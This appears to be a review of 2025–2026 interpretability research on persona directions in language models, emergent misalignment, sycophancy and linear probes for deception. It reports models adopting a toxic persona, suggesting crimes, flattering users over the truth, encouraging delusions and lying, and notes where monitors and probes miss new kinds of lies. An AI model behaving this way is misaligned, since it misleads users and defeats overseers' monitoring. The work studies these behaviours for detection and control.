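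The floor applied to every token, at 8 late layers of Qwen and 16 of Llama. It cut harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, arithmetic and emotional intelligence. In a simulated conversation, Qwen without the floor encouraged a user's growing delusions about AI sentience and dismissed a worried relative. With the floor, it hedged and nudged the user toward healthier behavior.

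Cutting the original success rates by 60% still lets at least a quarter of the jailbreak attempts succeed. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the threshold by comparing many settings on these same tests, and other settings did reduce benchmark scores, so the reported trade-off may look somewhat better than it is. The threshold is close to the Assistant's average position, so capping can alter ordinary replies. None of the four benchmarks tests fiction or role-play that a user has legitimately requested, where capping should do the most harm. Lu and colleagues tested no reasoning models, and they think a single linear direction is probably too simple a description of the Assistant.

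### What the characters share

A role-played character might replace the Assistant or be built on top of it. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared these possibilities using sparse autoencoders in a small Gemma 3 model. The model answered emotional messages as itself or as one of four characters (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and in a third setting it wrote stories.

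Many of the Assistant's features stayed active when the model played other characters. One feature, which makes the model validate the user's emotions, was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and for every character, including the dog. Another, tied to being a language model called Gemma, was active in 11% to 68% of samples, depending on the character. In stories, nearly all such features were active in at most 2.2% of samples. This contrast is partly due to the setup, since the story prompts contained no upset user to comfort. Still, it suggests that a character the model speaks *as* is closer to the Assistant than a character it writes *about*. Among the features that distinguished the settings, the Assistant and all four characters shared 24 at an early layer but only 9 at a later one, so they would be easier for a monitor to distinguish in the later layers.

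Danilov and colleagues also found two features that were active when the model spoke from inside a character or a story, which they call Immersive Simulation Mode. One was active in 4.3% of Assistant replies overall, but in 23% of replies to users who expressed stress. In those replies, the Assistant sometimes became theatrical and added stage directions. This fits the drift that Lu and colleagues saw with distressed users. Gemma entered the mode at once, whereas a Llama model entered it gradually over several turns.

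Personas also overlap with each other. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) extracted vectors for eight reasoning styles, such as *explorer*, and found that they spanned the equivalent of only 1.85 to 3.74 independent directions. At least some of the eight therefore cannot have directions of their own.

A flat subspace may be the wrong shape for personas. Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, recorded about 2,000 personas in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and concluded that they lie on a curved surface with 15 to 23 dimensions. They tested this by using distance to predict which of two personas behaves more like a third. Distance along the surface gave the right answer 66% to 68% of the time, compared with 61% to 62% for straight-line distance between activations and 50% for guessing, so accounting for curvature helped a little. But even the better measure failed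 on about a third of the comparisons, which were fairly easy because one persona came from the most similar 5% and the other from the least similar 20%. A curved surface also fits inside a flat subspace with enough dimensions, as the circle of weekdays does. Xu and colleagues needed 200 to 500 components to keep 99% of the variance. A monitor could still use linear methods, but with only a handful of components it would lose some of the differences between characters.

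### Where the structure comes from

The persona directions seem to come mostly from pretraining on text, which produces a *base model* that developers then turn into an assistant. When Lu and colleagues ran the base version of Gemma on replies written by the finished version, the top three components had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the finished model. Some of this similarity is unsurprising, since both versions read the same text. Steering gives better evidence. When Lu and colleagues added the Assistant Axis from finished models to base models, the base models' completions of phrases such as "My job is to" described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious or spiritual purpose. Much of the Assistant seems to come from helpful human characters in the pretraining text.

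In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) measured how early such directions appear. They use "persona vector" to mean the difference in means for one trait. They computed vectors for *evil*, *sycophantic*, *impolite* and *humorous* at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3 7B, an open model with published intermediate versions. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may exist even earlier, but the method only works once the model can write coherent text in character. *Evil* reached its full steering effect after about 12 billion tokens, while humor had barely emerged by the end.

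Vectors from these early versions still steered the fully trained assistant, although they initially had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the vectors at the end of pretraining. That is an overlap of 0.09, well above chance but far from a match. A direction can evidently steer a model long before it stops changing, so a steering test is weak evidence of whether a probe from one version of a model will work on the next.

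Later training mostly changed how strongly the model responded to these vectors. Steering toward *evil* and *sycophantic* became less effective mainly after direct preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found broadly the same pattern in a second model, Apertus 8B. If assistant training weakens traits without removing them, a jailbreak or further training could use the same directions to strengthen them again.

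### The Assistant in 31 languages

The refusal direction carries over well between languages, but the Assistant Axis is less consistent. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) rebuilt the axis in 31 languages for Qwen3-32B, using 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. Cosines with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with a mean of 0.743. Noise explains little of this variation, because two separate runs agreed at 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili.

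The axis resembled the English one more closely in languages with more text on the web. Chinese was an exception, with a cosine of only 0.621 with English, even though the model's developer is Chinese and the training data probably contain a lot of Chinese text. The axes still seem to concern the same thing. Yoo and colleagues used a method that links directions to the words they make a model more likely to produce, and in 26 languages the first match was "recommendations" or "policies".

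These differences are a problem for activation capping. With a floor set in English, the average default activation is above the floor in English but below it in each of the other 30 languages. Capping would therefore alter the model's normal behavior in all 30, and most in the languages with the least text. The choice of direction mattered less. When Yoo and colleagues steered away from the Assistant in nine languages, each language's own axis produced harmful help only 2.1 percentage points more often than the English axis. They machine-translated all the prompts without human checks, which could have distorted the results most in the smaller languages.

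### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Broad misbehavior caused by training on a narrow bad task is called *emergent misalignment*. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, which suggests that the model learns something about the kind of author who would write such code.

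Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. They looked for what had changed inside the model with a sparse autoencoder of 2.1 million features. They ranked the features by how much their activity rose after the training, steered the model with each of the top 1,000, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

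The most powerful was a "toxic persona" feature. In pretraining text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats, it is most active on jailbreaks that assign the model a persona. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misalignment, and subtracting it from the misaligned models reduced it. Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters in pretraining, some of them malicious. On their account, training on bad answers strengthens a malicious character because that character makes the bad answers more likely, and this strengthens the character's other behaviors too.

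The increase in the feature's activity also perfectly separated the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. It was noticeable when only 5% of the training data were bad, even though the standard test found no misaligned answers at that level. But these results are about whole models, based on averages over 44 prompts and a comparison with the original model, and they don't show that the feature could identify a single bad reply in use. Training a misaligned model on about 120 examples of secure code was enough to bring its misalignment score down to 0.1%.

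Misalignment involved more than one persona, however. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm, and their directions were related to the toxic feature's but distinct from it. Steering with the toxic feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors. A monitor that tracked only the toxic persona could miss bad advice from a sarcastic one.

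In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis in four open-weight models. For each model, they compared a version trained on harmful medical, legal or security advice with one trained on good advice in the same field, so that changes due to the subject would cancel out. From the features that had changed most, they picked about 30 per model whose descriptions looked relevant, and steered the model with each.

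| Model | Misaligned answers after harmful training | Misaligned answers when steering the original model with its best feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 25–35% | 62% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17–28% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23–27% | 25% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21–27% | 16% |

The 62% came from a feature that responds to attempts to turn the assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" version of itself. It is the highest rate from 29 features tried at several strengths, on a test of only eight questions with 30 answers each, so it shows steering at its most effective. Only about a fifth of the chosen features caused any misalignment, and random features from the same pool almost never did. How much a feature's activity rose in training did not predict how well it steered, so the features that change most are not necessarily the best ones to monitor.

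Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features. They found stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and a lot of mockery. Training on these documents did not produce coherent misalignment, even when they were reformatted as answers to questions. But training on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same documents produced it in up to 10.8% of answers. Pairs written from random documents had a weaker effect. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the training may attach an existing character to the assistant's role, and that answers in the usual assistant format do this more efficiently than stories about villains.

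### Is the harmful persona separable?

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested most directly whether the harmful persona has its own subspace. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B write an answer, then ran the same text through the model twice, once with a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with one that described the speaker as cautious. Because the text was identical, the difference in activations had to come from the description of the speaker. These differences gave a four-dimensional subspace for each of four subject areas, before the model had any harmful training.

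The persona subspaces for different subjects had an average overlap of 0.513, compared with less than 0.001 by chance. The part they shared had an overlap of 0.182 with a subspace for writing style and 0.097 with one for topic. Most of the shared part therefore lies outside those two subspaces, although both overlaps are at least 60 times the chance level. The shared part also had a cosine of 0.565 with the assistant direction.

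When Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the activations throughout harmful training, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random subspace had no effect. The drop also occurred when Nadaf removed only the part of the persona subspace perpendicular to the assistant direction. Adding the persona subspace to the model without the harmful training produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. Judging by these ablation and steering results, the persona seems to be a real cause of the misalignment.

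But the model also stopped learning the narrow bad behavior it was being trained on, which fell from 90% to zero. Both figures come from the same judge's alignment scores, so some of that drop was inevitable. Still, the experiment can't distinguish a harmful disposition from the mere ability to portray a reckless adviser. Removing the subspace only after training reduced misalignment by about 36%, so most of the behavior remained. All of these results come from one model.

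Harmful training may also change the persona space itself. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that after training on insecure code, a Qwen3 model's activations for different persona prompts varied along fewer effective directions, especially in the last layers. This result comes from one training run per condition. If it holds up, a persona map made before such training could become less reliable afterward, when a monitor would need it.

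## Is sycophancy one mode or several?

Moskvoretskii and colleagues computed a single vector for sycophancy, as most earlier researchers had done. But sycophancy can mean endorsing a false claim, praising the user, adopting the user's opinion, or abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. Praise and agreement seem to have separate directions. The evidence for finer divisions is weaker and varies between models. Researchers disagree partly because they read the activations at different points in the conversation.

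### Agreement and praise

Vennemeyer and colleagues sort replies by whether the model agrees with the user's claim and whether its answer is correct.

| | Model's answer is correct | Model's answer is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Model agrees with the user | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement |
| Model disagrees with the user | Correct disagreement | Incorrect disagreement |

Praise is a separate label because it can accompany any answer. If a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5, and the model calls them brilliant and says the answer is 5, the reply counts as both sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise.

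To exclude agreement that comes from ignorance, Vennemeyer and colleagues kept only the questions the model could answer reliably when the user expressed no opinion. The correct answer had to be at least 2.7 times as probable as the next best one and appear in at least 80% of 50 sampled answers.

They built nine datasets from templates, one of arithmetic problems and eight of simple facts, such as which country a city is in. Some replies contained remarks like "You are not exceptional", so that a detector couldn't succeed just by spotting flattering adjectives. They then computed a difference in means for each behavior from activations at the end of the reply.

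In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were nearly identical in the early layers, with a cosine of about 0.99. The activations there distinguish agreement from disagreement but barely distinguish the two kinds of agreement. The cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose moderately from layer 30 onward. The direction for praise had a cosine below 0.2 with both agreement directions at every layer. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

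The split between the two kinds of agreement may reflect truth as much as deference. By definition, the model's answer is false in every sycophantic agreement and true in every genuine one, so a direction for false statements would separate them well. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* provides some evidence that deference is distinct from falsehood. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) steered a small Gemma 3 model through its attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Steering along a direction for truthfulness made the answers more accurate but did not stop the model from dropping correct answers when challenged. Steering against a direction for sycophancy made the model drop them less often. But they studied pushback, so their results don't settle what the directions in Qwen3-30B represent.

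### The steering test

Vennemeyer and colleagues next steered three models along each direction. The table shows the change in the targeted behavior, in percentage points, with the largest change in either of the other two behaviors in parentheses. Both figures are averages over all layers.

| Behavior steered | Qwen3 30B | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 (1.0) | 10.4 (1.5) | 7.1 (0.6) |
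| Genuine agreement | 8.7 (0.4) | 4.1 (0.2) | 7.6 (2.2) |
| Praise | 9.3 (0.4) | 3.9 (0.0) | 38.8 (7.9) |

The cross-effects between the two kinds of agreement are small, but this test could hardly have found large ones. Because of the knowledge filter, the unsteered model agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones. Vennemeyer and colleagues then steered *toward* sycophantic agreement and *away from* genuine agreement. A single control for agreement would produce the same results, because turning it up could increase agreement only with false claims, and turning it down would reduce agreement almost only with true ones.

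The evidence on praise is better. In the Qwen models, adding the praise direction barely changed agreement with false claims, although agreement had plenty of room to rise.

A more informative test of the two kinds of agreement used questions about common misconceptions, without the knowledge filter. Qwen3-30B agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its outputs and with true claims in 6.2%, so both rates had room to rise or fall. Subtracting the direction for sycophantic agreement lowered agreement with misinformation by 4.5 points and agreement with true claims by 0.2. Adding the direction for genuine agreement raised agreement with true claims by 2.9 points and agreement with misinformation by 0.9. The two kinds of agreement are therefore partly independent, but the effects are small given that the steering multiplier was 32, up from 4 in the earlier test.

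Results were mixed in longer conversations where a user keeps pressing a false belief. Steering toward sycophantic agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 turns for steering toward genuine agreement. But both kinds of steering increased the number of times the model reversed its position by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10 respectively.

As with refusal, low cosines don't show that the mechanisms are separate. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) compared three of the role vectors released by Lu and colleagues (*skeptic*, *judge* and *devil's advocate*) with a vector built specifically to control sycophancy. The cosines between the role vectors and the targeted vector were all below 0.17 in absolute value. Yet on average, the role vectors reduced the model's preference for answers that matched the user's stated philosophical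 view 68% as much as the targeted vector did in Gemma 2 27B, and 98% as much in Qwen 3 32B.

Random vectors also reduced sycophancy in Qwen, which makes the Qwen figure less impressive. Random vectors did very little in Gemma, so at least in that model, several nearly perpendicular directions seem to affect the same behavior.

### Three styles of agreeing

Jain and colleagues divide sycophancy by apparent motive into three styles: *affiliative* (agreeing to keep relations warm), *ingratiating* (flattering to win approval), and *conflict-avoidant* (giving in to avoid a confrontation). They produced each style in Gemma 2 9B by describing a suitable character in the system prompt.

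The styles are hard to tell apart in the text. A language model classified each reply as one of the three styles, neutral, or deliberately unsycophantic. It was right 57.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It correctly labeled 72% of the ingratiating replies but only 19% of the conflict-avoidant ones, which it usually mislabeled as affiliative.

The probes were perfectly accurate from layer 14 onward, but they might have been detecting only the instructions in the prompt. Each style had its own system prompt, and Jain and colleagues read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

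To check this, they wrote 80 scenarios with no description of a character, 20 for each style and 20 neutral ones. The scenarios meant to elicit affiliative agreement had a vulnerable person who wanted reassurance, those for ingratiation offered a chance of recognition or promotion, and those for conflict avoidance had a hostile person. New probes distinguished the three styles in held-out scenarios with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18 and 100% by layer 22, compared with 33% for guessing.

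This control shows that the styles differ in more than the wording of the persona prompts, but the probes may still be detecting the type of situation. For example, the scenarios for conflict avoidance all involved a threat of anger or retaliation, which a classifier that saw only the text might well detect. The probes also read the activations before the reply, so they would give the same score even if the model went on to disagree with the hostile person.

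Jain and colleagues also applied the probes trained on persona prompts to the new scenarios. These probes were close to chance at first, but reached 81.7% at layer 22 after the two sets of activations were rescaled to the same mean and spread. This suggests the two sets share something the probes can detect, but it could again be subject matter, because the conflict-avoidant persona prompt also mentions backlash and confrontation.

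The three styles also have a lot in common. At layer 18, the cosines between their average shifts from neutral activations ranged from 0.63 to 0.87, and the styles relied on largely the same attention heads. So far, they look more like variations on one mode than three modes, but Jain and colleagues studied only one model and have not yet tested whether steering can turn one style into another.

### Facts and opinions

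*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) examines whether a model is in the same internal state when it gives in about a fact as when it gives in about an opinion. In one factual conversation, the user says that the Nile flows from the Atlantic into Lake Victoria, the assistant corrects this, and the user insists. In the opinion conversations, the user states a strong view, the assistant responds with a more neutral one, and the user objects. The models under study wrote the next reply, and GPT-5 labeled whether they had given in.

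Baez and colleagues trained probes on one kind of conversation and tested them on the other, using activations from the end of the reply.

| Model | Probe trained on | AUROC on facts | AUROC on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Opinions | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Both | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Facts | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Opinions | 0.70 | 0.92 |
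| Llama 3.1 8B | Both | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The steering results followed the same pattern. In Gemma, the factual and opinion directions had a cosine of 0.84, and each worked about as well on the other kind of conversation as on its own. In Llama, the cosine was −0.11, and each had less effect on the other kind. The factual direction changed the rate of factual sycophancy by 22 points, and the opinion direction changed it by 11. The opinion direction changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 points, and the factual direction changed it by 19.

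Sycophancy may look like one mode in Gemma partly because of the words Gemma uses. A classifier that used only the words of Gemma's replies scored 0.97 on facts and 0.91 on opinions, nearly as high as the probes. In the published examples, Gemma gives in with phrases like "You're absolutely right" on both kinds of question. The same kind of classifier scored 0.88 and 0.84 on Llama's replies, so Llama's activations added a little more beyond the words.

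The probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 0.92 on each in Llama, even though the two steering directions were almost perpendicular. A single linear probe can therefore detect both kinds of sycophancy even if they share no direction, as long as it is trained on both. Steering worked somewhat better with two separate vectors than with one combined vector. With the combined vector, the lowest sycophancy rates that Baez and colleagues reached in Llama without spoiling the replies were 11% for facts and 14% for opinions. With two vectors whose strengths could be adjusted separately, they reached 9% and 7%. Some improvement was to be expected, because two adjustable strengths offer more settings than one.

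### Giving in to pushback

In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions, then objected to the answers by expressing doubt, claiming expertise, sounding upset, or saying that everyone else disagreed. The models replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 42% and 43% of cases. Aamir and Bin Adil then looked for a linear direction, just before the second answer, that separated the cases where the model gave in from those where it kept its answer, but they found no usable one.

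Their validation protocol has five parts:

- *Matched questions.* They subtract activations only between conversations about the same question, then average the differences. Otherwise the direction might separate hard questions from easy ones.
- *Held-out questions.* They score each question with a direction computed from the other questions. Holding out single conversations would not be enough, because conversations about the same question share most of their text.
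- *Shuffled labels.* They shuffle the labels within each question 20 times and repeat the analysis, which shows what scores the method produces when there is nothing to find.
- *A positive control.* They run the same procedure on a difference that certainly exists, namely whether the prompt contains any pushback.
- *A pass mark set in advance.* The direction needs an AUROC of at least 0.70 and a score more than two standard deviations above the average for shuffled labels.

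In a pilot with Qwen, using 52 conversations and 1,536 coordinates, the direction scored 0.81 on the data used to compute it but 0.53 on held-out questions, which shows why held-out testing is necessary. In the full study, the best held-out scores were 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama, so both models failed. The positive control scored 1.00 in both.

The positive control shows that the procedure works on an easy case, where the difference is plainly visible in the text. It doesn't show that the procedure could find a subtle internal state with only 40 to 48 matched questions. The result is good evidence against a *strong* single direction at that point in these two models, and weaker evidence against anything else.

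Two months later, the same researchers extended the work to eight models in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026). All five models with 3 billion parameters or fewer failed again. The three larger ones passed, with scores of 0.78 for Qwen 7B, 0.72 for Qwen 14B and 0.71 for Llama 8B. Ablating the direction in Qwen 7B reduced how often the model gave in from 17.8% to 13.0%, leaving roughly three quarters of the behavior. The same ablation had no clear effect in Llama 8B, and the researchers did not run it on Qwen 14B.

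Aamir and Bin Adil acknowledge a flaw in their design. Each question appears only once with each kind of pushback, so when they compare giving in with holding firm on the same question, the user's objection always differs too. They therefore also computed directions within each kind of pushback. All of these had positive cosines with the main direction, so the wording of the objection probably doesn't fully explain that direction.

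### Why the results differ

Model size explains some of the disagreement, since only the larger models passed the pushback test. But it can't explain how Genadi and colleagues identified the same behavior with 99.6% accuracy in a model with 4 billion parameters. The more likely reason is when the activations were read, because detecting that a model has given in is much easier than predicting that it will. Genadi and colleagues' labeled examples appear to include the model's second answer, which often opens with an apology when the model gives in. Vennemeyer and colleagues and Baez and colleagues also read the activations after the reply. Aamir and Bin Adil read them before it, so their probe has to predict what the model will do.

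Genadi and colleagues could detect the behavior almost perfectly with a probe, but steering Gemma's residual stream along the probe's direction left the rate of giving in at about 41%. Steering a few selected attention heads lowered the rate to 34% in Gemma and from 52% to 25% in a small Llama model. A search confined to the residual stream may therefore miss the places where intervention works best.

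The broadest division, between praise and agreement, depends most on definitions. A model can do either without the other, so their directions unsurprisingly differ.

The models also seem to differ. Baez and colleagues applied one procedure to two models of similar size and got opposite answers about facts and opinions, although each model wrote its own replies, so the data were not identical. In the trivia experiments, too, Qwen 7B gave up correct answers more often when the user simply expressed doubt, while Llama 8B did so more often when the user sounded upset. A map of sycophancy made in one model may therefore be wrong for another, even if both flatter and agree at similar rates.

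## Is there a single subspace for deception?

A model that endorses a user's false claim, when it would otherwise give the right answer, is arguably lying. Models also lie to protect an employer, to hide what they can do, or because someone told them to. Researchers have looked for one direction that marks all these kinds of lies. They can usually find a direction that detects every kind in their training data, but it often fails on kinds they left out.

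### False, believed false, or meant to mislead

Suppose a model writes that the brakes of a used car are sound. A probe that reacts to this sentence may be tracking whether it is false, whether the model believes it is false, or whether the model means to mislead someone. Often a sentence has some of these properties but not others.

| Situation | False | Believed false | Meant to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
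| The brakes are worn, but the model's records list them as new | Yes | No | No |
| The brakes are worn, and the model tells a buyer otherwise to make a sale | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model thinks it is lying, but a mechanic has just replaced the brakes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The brakes are fine, and the model mentions them to distract a buyer from a failing engine | No | No | Yes |
| The user asked for a play, and a crooked salesman speaks the line | Yes | Yes | No |

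Researchers can't observe a model's beliefs directly, so they usually infer them from what it says when it has no reason to lie. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) calls this the model's default belief and checks it by asking each question five times. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts such a belief. This definition excludes honest mistakes, but it also excludes the misleading truth about the brakes. A model's apparent belief can also change during a conversation. *Not One Belief* (2026) trained a truth probe on the model's first answers and then kept the probe fixed. Its output followed whichever answer the model settled on after the user spoke again.

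Training data often doesn't determine which property a probe tracks. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows this with a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret number, 0 or 1, and the model is supposed to tell an ally the true number and a rival the other one. The true number and the prescribed answer are always the same with allies, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either. They are always opposite with rivals, so a probe that scores an AUROC of *a* for the true number must score 1 − *a* for the prescribed answer.

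Jayabahu trained such a probe on a Gemma 2 model that had learned, through rewards, to lie to rivals every time. At the final layer, the probe's AUROC for the truth was 0.006 in conversations with rivals. A second probe, trained on conversations with both allies and rivals, recovered the truth perfectly from the same activations, so the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model had stopped representing the truth. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may only have detected a copy of the number in the prompt. Its result shows that the truth was still decodable, but not that the model used it.

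### One direction, many, or a spectrum

Some researchers argue that models represent deception in much the same way wherever it occurs. *Rift* (2026) makes the especially strong claim that different models share the geometry of deception. After the models' activations were converted into a common code, a probe trained on a Qwen model detected deception in Phi-3 and SmolLM2. The signal also carried over to other ways of eliciting lies and to other languages.

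Others think that truth has a separate direction for each task. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes to distinguish a model's correct answers from its wrong ones on seven sets of questions, including trivia, biology and arithmetic. Most pairs of probes had cosines below 0.5 and transferred poorly. Probes trained on six sets also transferred poorly to the seventh, as did the best weighted combination of the other six directions. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports even lower cosines between directions for three tasks in five models, with none above 0.31.

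These results are weaker evidence about deception than they seem. A cosine of 0.5 is far above chance, which is about 0.02 in a space of 3,584 dimensions. The models were also answering questions with no reason to deceive anyone. A probe for wrong answers may be detecting the model's uncertainty, and the model could well represent uncertainty about arithmetic differently from uncertainty about biology.

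*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that both sides are partly right, because the same activations contain some directions that track truth in every domain, some that track it in only one, and many in between. A probe trained on one domain picks up a mix of these directions, so a general direction may exist even if the probe fails in other domains, and domain-specific directions may exist even if it succeeds.

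All three positions describe deception by its direction in activation space, but it may also differ from honesty in the size of the region it occupies. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that deceptive answers flip more easily than honest ones when one paraphrases the question, resamples the answer or adds noise to the activations. The paper suggests that deception occupies narrower regions of the space.

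### Five kinds of truth and two unusual kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues tested the spectrum hypothesis on true and false statements of five types: definitional (a triangle has three sides), empirical (Paris is the capital of France), logical, fictional (Peter Pan can fly) and ethical. They collected 4,000 ethical statements and about 1,200 of each other type.

They added two kinds of lying. For *sycophantic lying*, they asked Llama-3.3-70B a science question, then asked it again as a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. The model switched to the user's answer 8.5% of the time, and they counted these replies as lies. In the honest comparison cases, the same user preferred the model's original answer. The model agreed with the user in both groups, so a probe could not tell lies from honest answers by detecting agreement.

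In *expectation-inverted lying*, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. True statements then counted as lies, because they violated what the user expected. Few people would call this lying, but it is a useful test because it reverses the usual link between lies and falsehood.

Every probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind of data. Probes trained on any of the five truth types also worked well on the other four, and on some existing tests in which a model deceives to achieve a goal, such as hiding insider trading. But they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. A probe that detected only falsehood should have scored far below 0.5 on the expectation-inverted set, so these probes apparently did not cleanly track either falsehood or broken expectations. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the five truth types.

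A single probe trained on all the domains did about as well on each as the best specialized probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists, which is true in a weak sense. Suppose factual lies raise the first coordinate of the activation, sycophantic lies raise the second, and each coordinate is noise for the other kind of lie. A probe for either kind would then score 0.5 on the other, but the sum of the two coordinates would detect both, even though the two kinds of lie have nothing in common. Similarly, one probe detected both of Llama's kinds of sycophancy, although their steering directions were nearly perpendicular.

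Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general directions may be mixtures of this kind. A monitor that uses a mixture would catch only the kinds of lies that went into it, whereas one that uses a feature common to all lies should also catch new kinds. Their results don't conflict much with those of Azizian and colleagues, who found that a probe trained on all seven tasks did only slightly worse than the specialized probes. In both studies, a probe could cover many domains if its training data included them, but could fail badly on a domain missing from that data.

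### Why the ordinary cosine misleads

The probes for definitional and empirical truth had an ordinary cosine near zero, yet the definitional probe scored 0.99 on empirical statements. To explain cases like this, Ying and colleagues used the *Mahalanobis cosine similarity*. For probes w and w′, it is

cos_Σ(w, w′) = wᵀΣw′ / (√(wᵀΣw) · √(w′ᵀΣw′))

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much each coordinate varies and which ones vary together. The result equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data.

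For example, take two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 100 and 0.01, and the probes (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they seem to point in nearly opposite directions. Their Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 0.09)/(100 + 0.09), or 0.998. The second coordinate barely varies, so the probes' opposite weights on it have almost no effect on the scores. Real activations also vary little in most directions. Llama's have 8,192 coordinates, but the data varied along the equivalent of fewer than 100 dimensions.

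Across pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine between a probe and a second probe trained on the test domain predicted the first probe's AUROC on that domain almost perfectly (R² = 0.98). The ordinary cosine predicted it less well (R² = 0.56).

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, explain why the relationship is so close. Let s be the gap between a probe's average scores for the two classes, divided by the spread of scores within a class. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve, then

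AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the classes are also equally large and the reference probe separates them very well, the Mahalanobis cosine is close to s/√(4 + s²). At s = 1, the cosine is 0.45 and the AUROC is 0.76. At s = 2, they are 0.71 and 0.92. Both curves flatten as s grows, and the flattening nearly cancels out, so each additional 0.1 of cosine adds about 0.06 to the AUROC.

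In this follow-up, R² stayed above 0.93 across three models, several layers and tasks unrelated to truth. It fell to 0.79 when the reference probe was a difference in means, the kind of direction used in most work on refusal, personas and sycophancy. Al Zami and colleagues got 0.67 for such directions, compared with 0.41 for the ordinary cosine.

The high R² is less surprising than it sounds because a nearly perfect reference probe reproduces the labels, so correlating with its scores is almost the same as correlating with the labels. Training the reference probe also requires labeled lies of the target kind, which could be used to test the original probe directly. The Mahalanobis cosine therefore can't show in advance whether a monitor will catch a new kind of lie. It is mainly useful for showing that a near-zero ordinary cosine is poor evidence that two domains have unrelated truth directions.

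### Erasing the general directions

Ying and colleagues used repeated erasure to look for both ends of their spectrum, directions that track truth across domains and directions that track it in only one. They trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this on what was left. The first direction was 85% to 100% accurate, depending on the domain, and the next four also worked across domains. They then removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains. After that, new probes trained on a single domain still identified truth accurately in that domain but were near chance in the others.

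In another experiment, they erased everything that linearly predicted one type of truth. New probes still worked perfectly on the remaining types, but each now transferred to some domains and failed on others. When they fitted a simple model to these patterns, most of the capacity went to directions shared by three to six domains. This is the best evidence for the middle of the spectrum, though some of the domain-specific directions may reflect quirks of the datasets, because a language model wrote most of the statements and their false versions.

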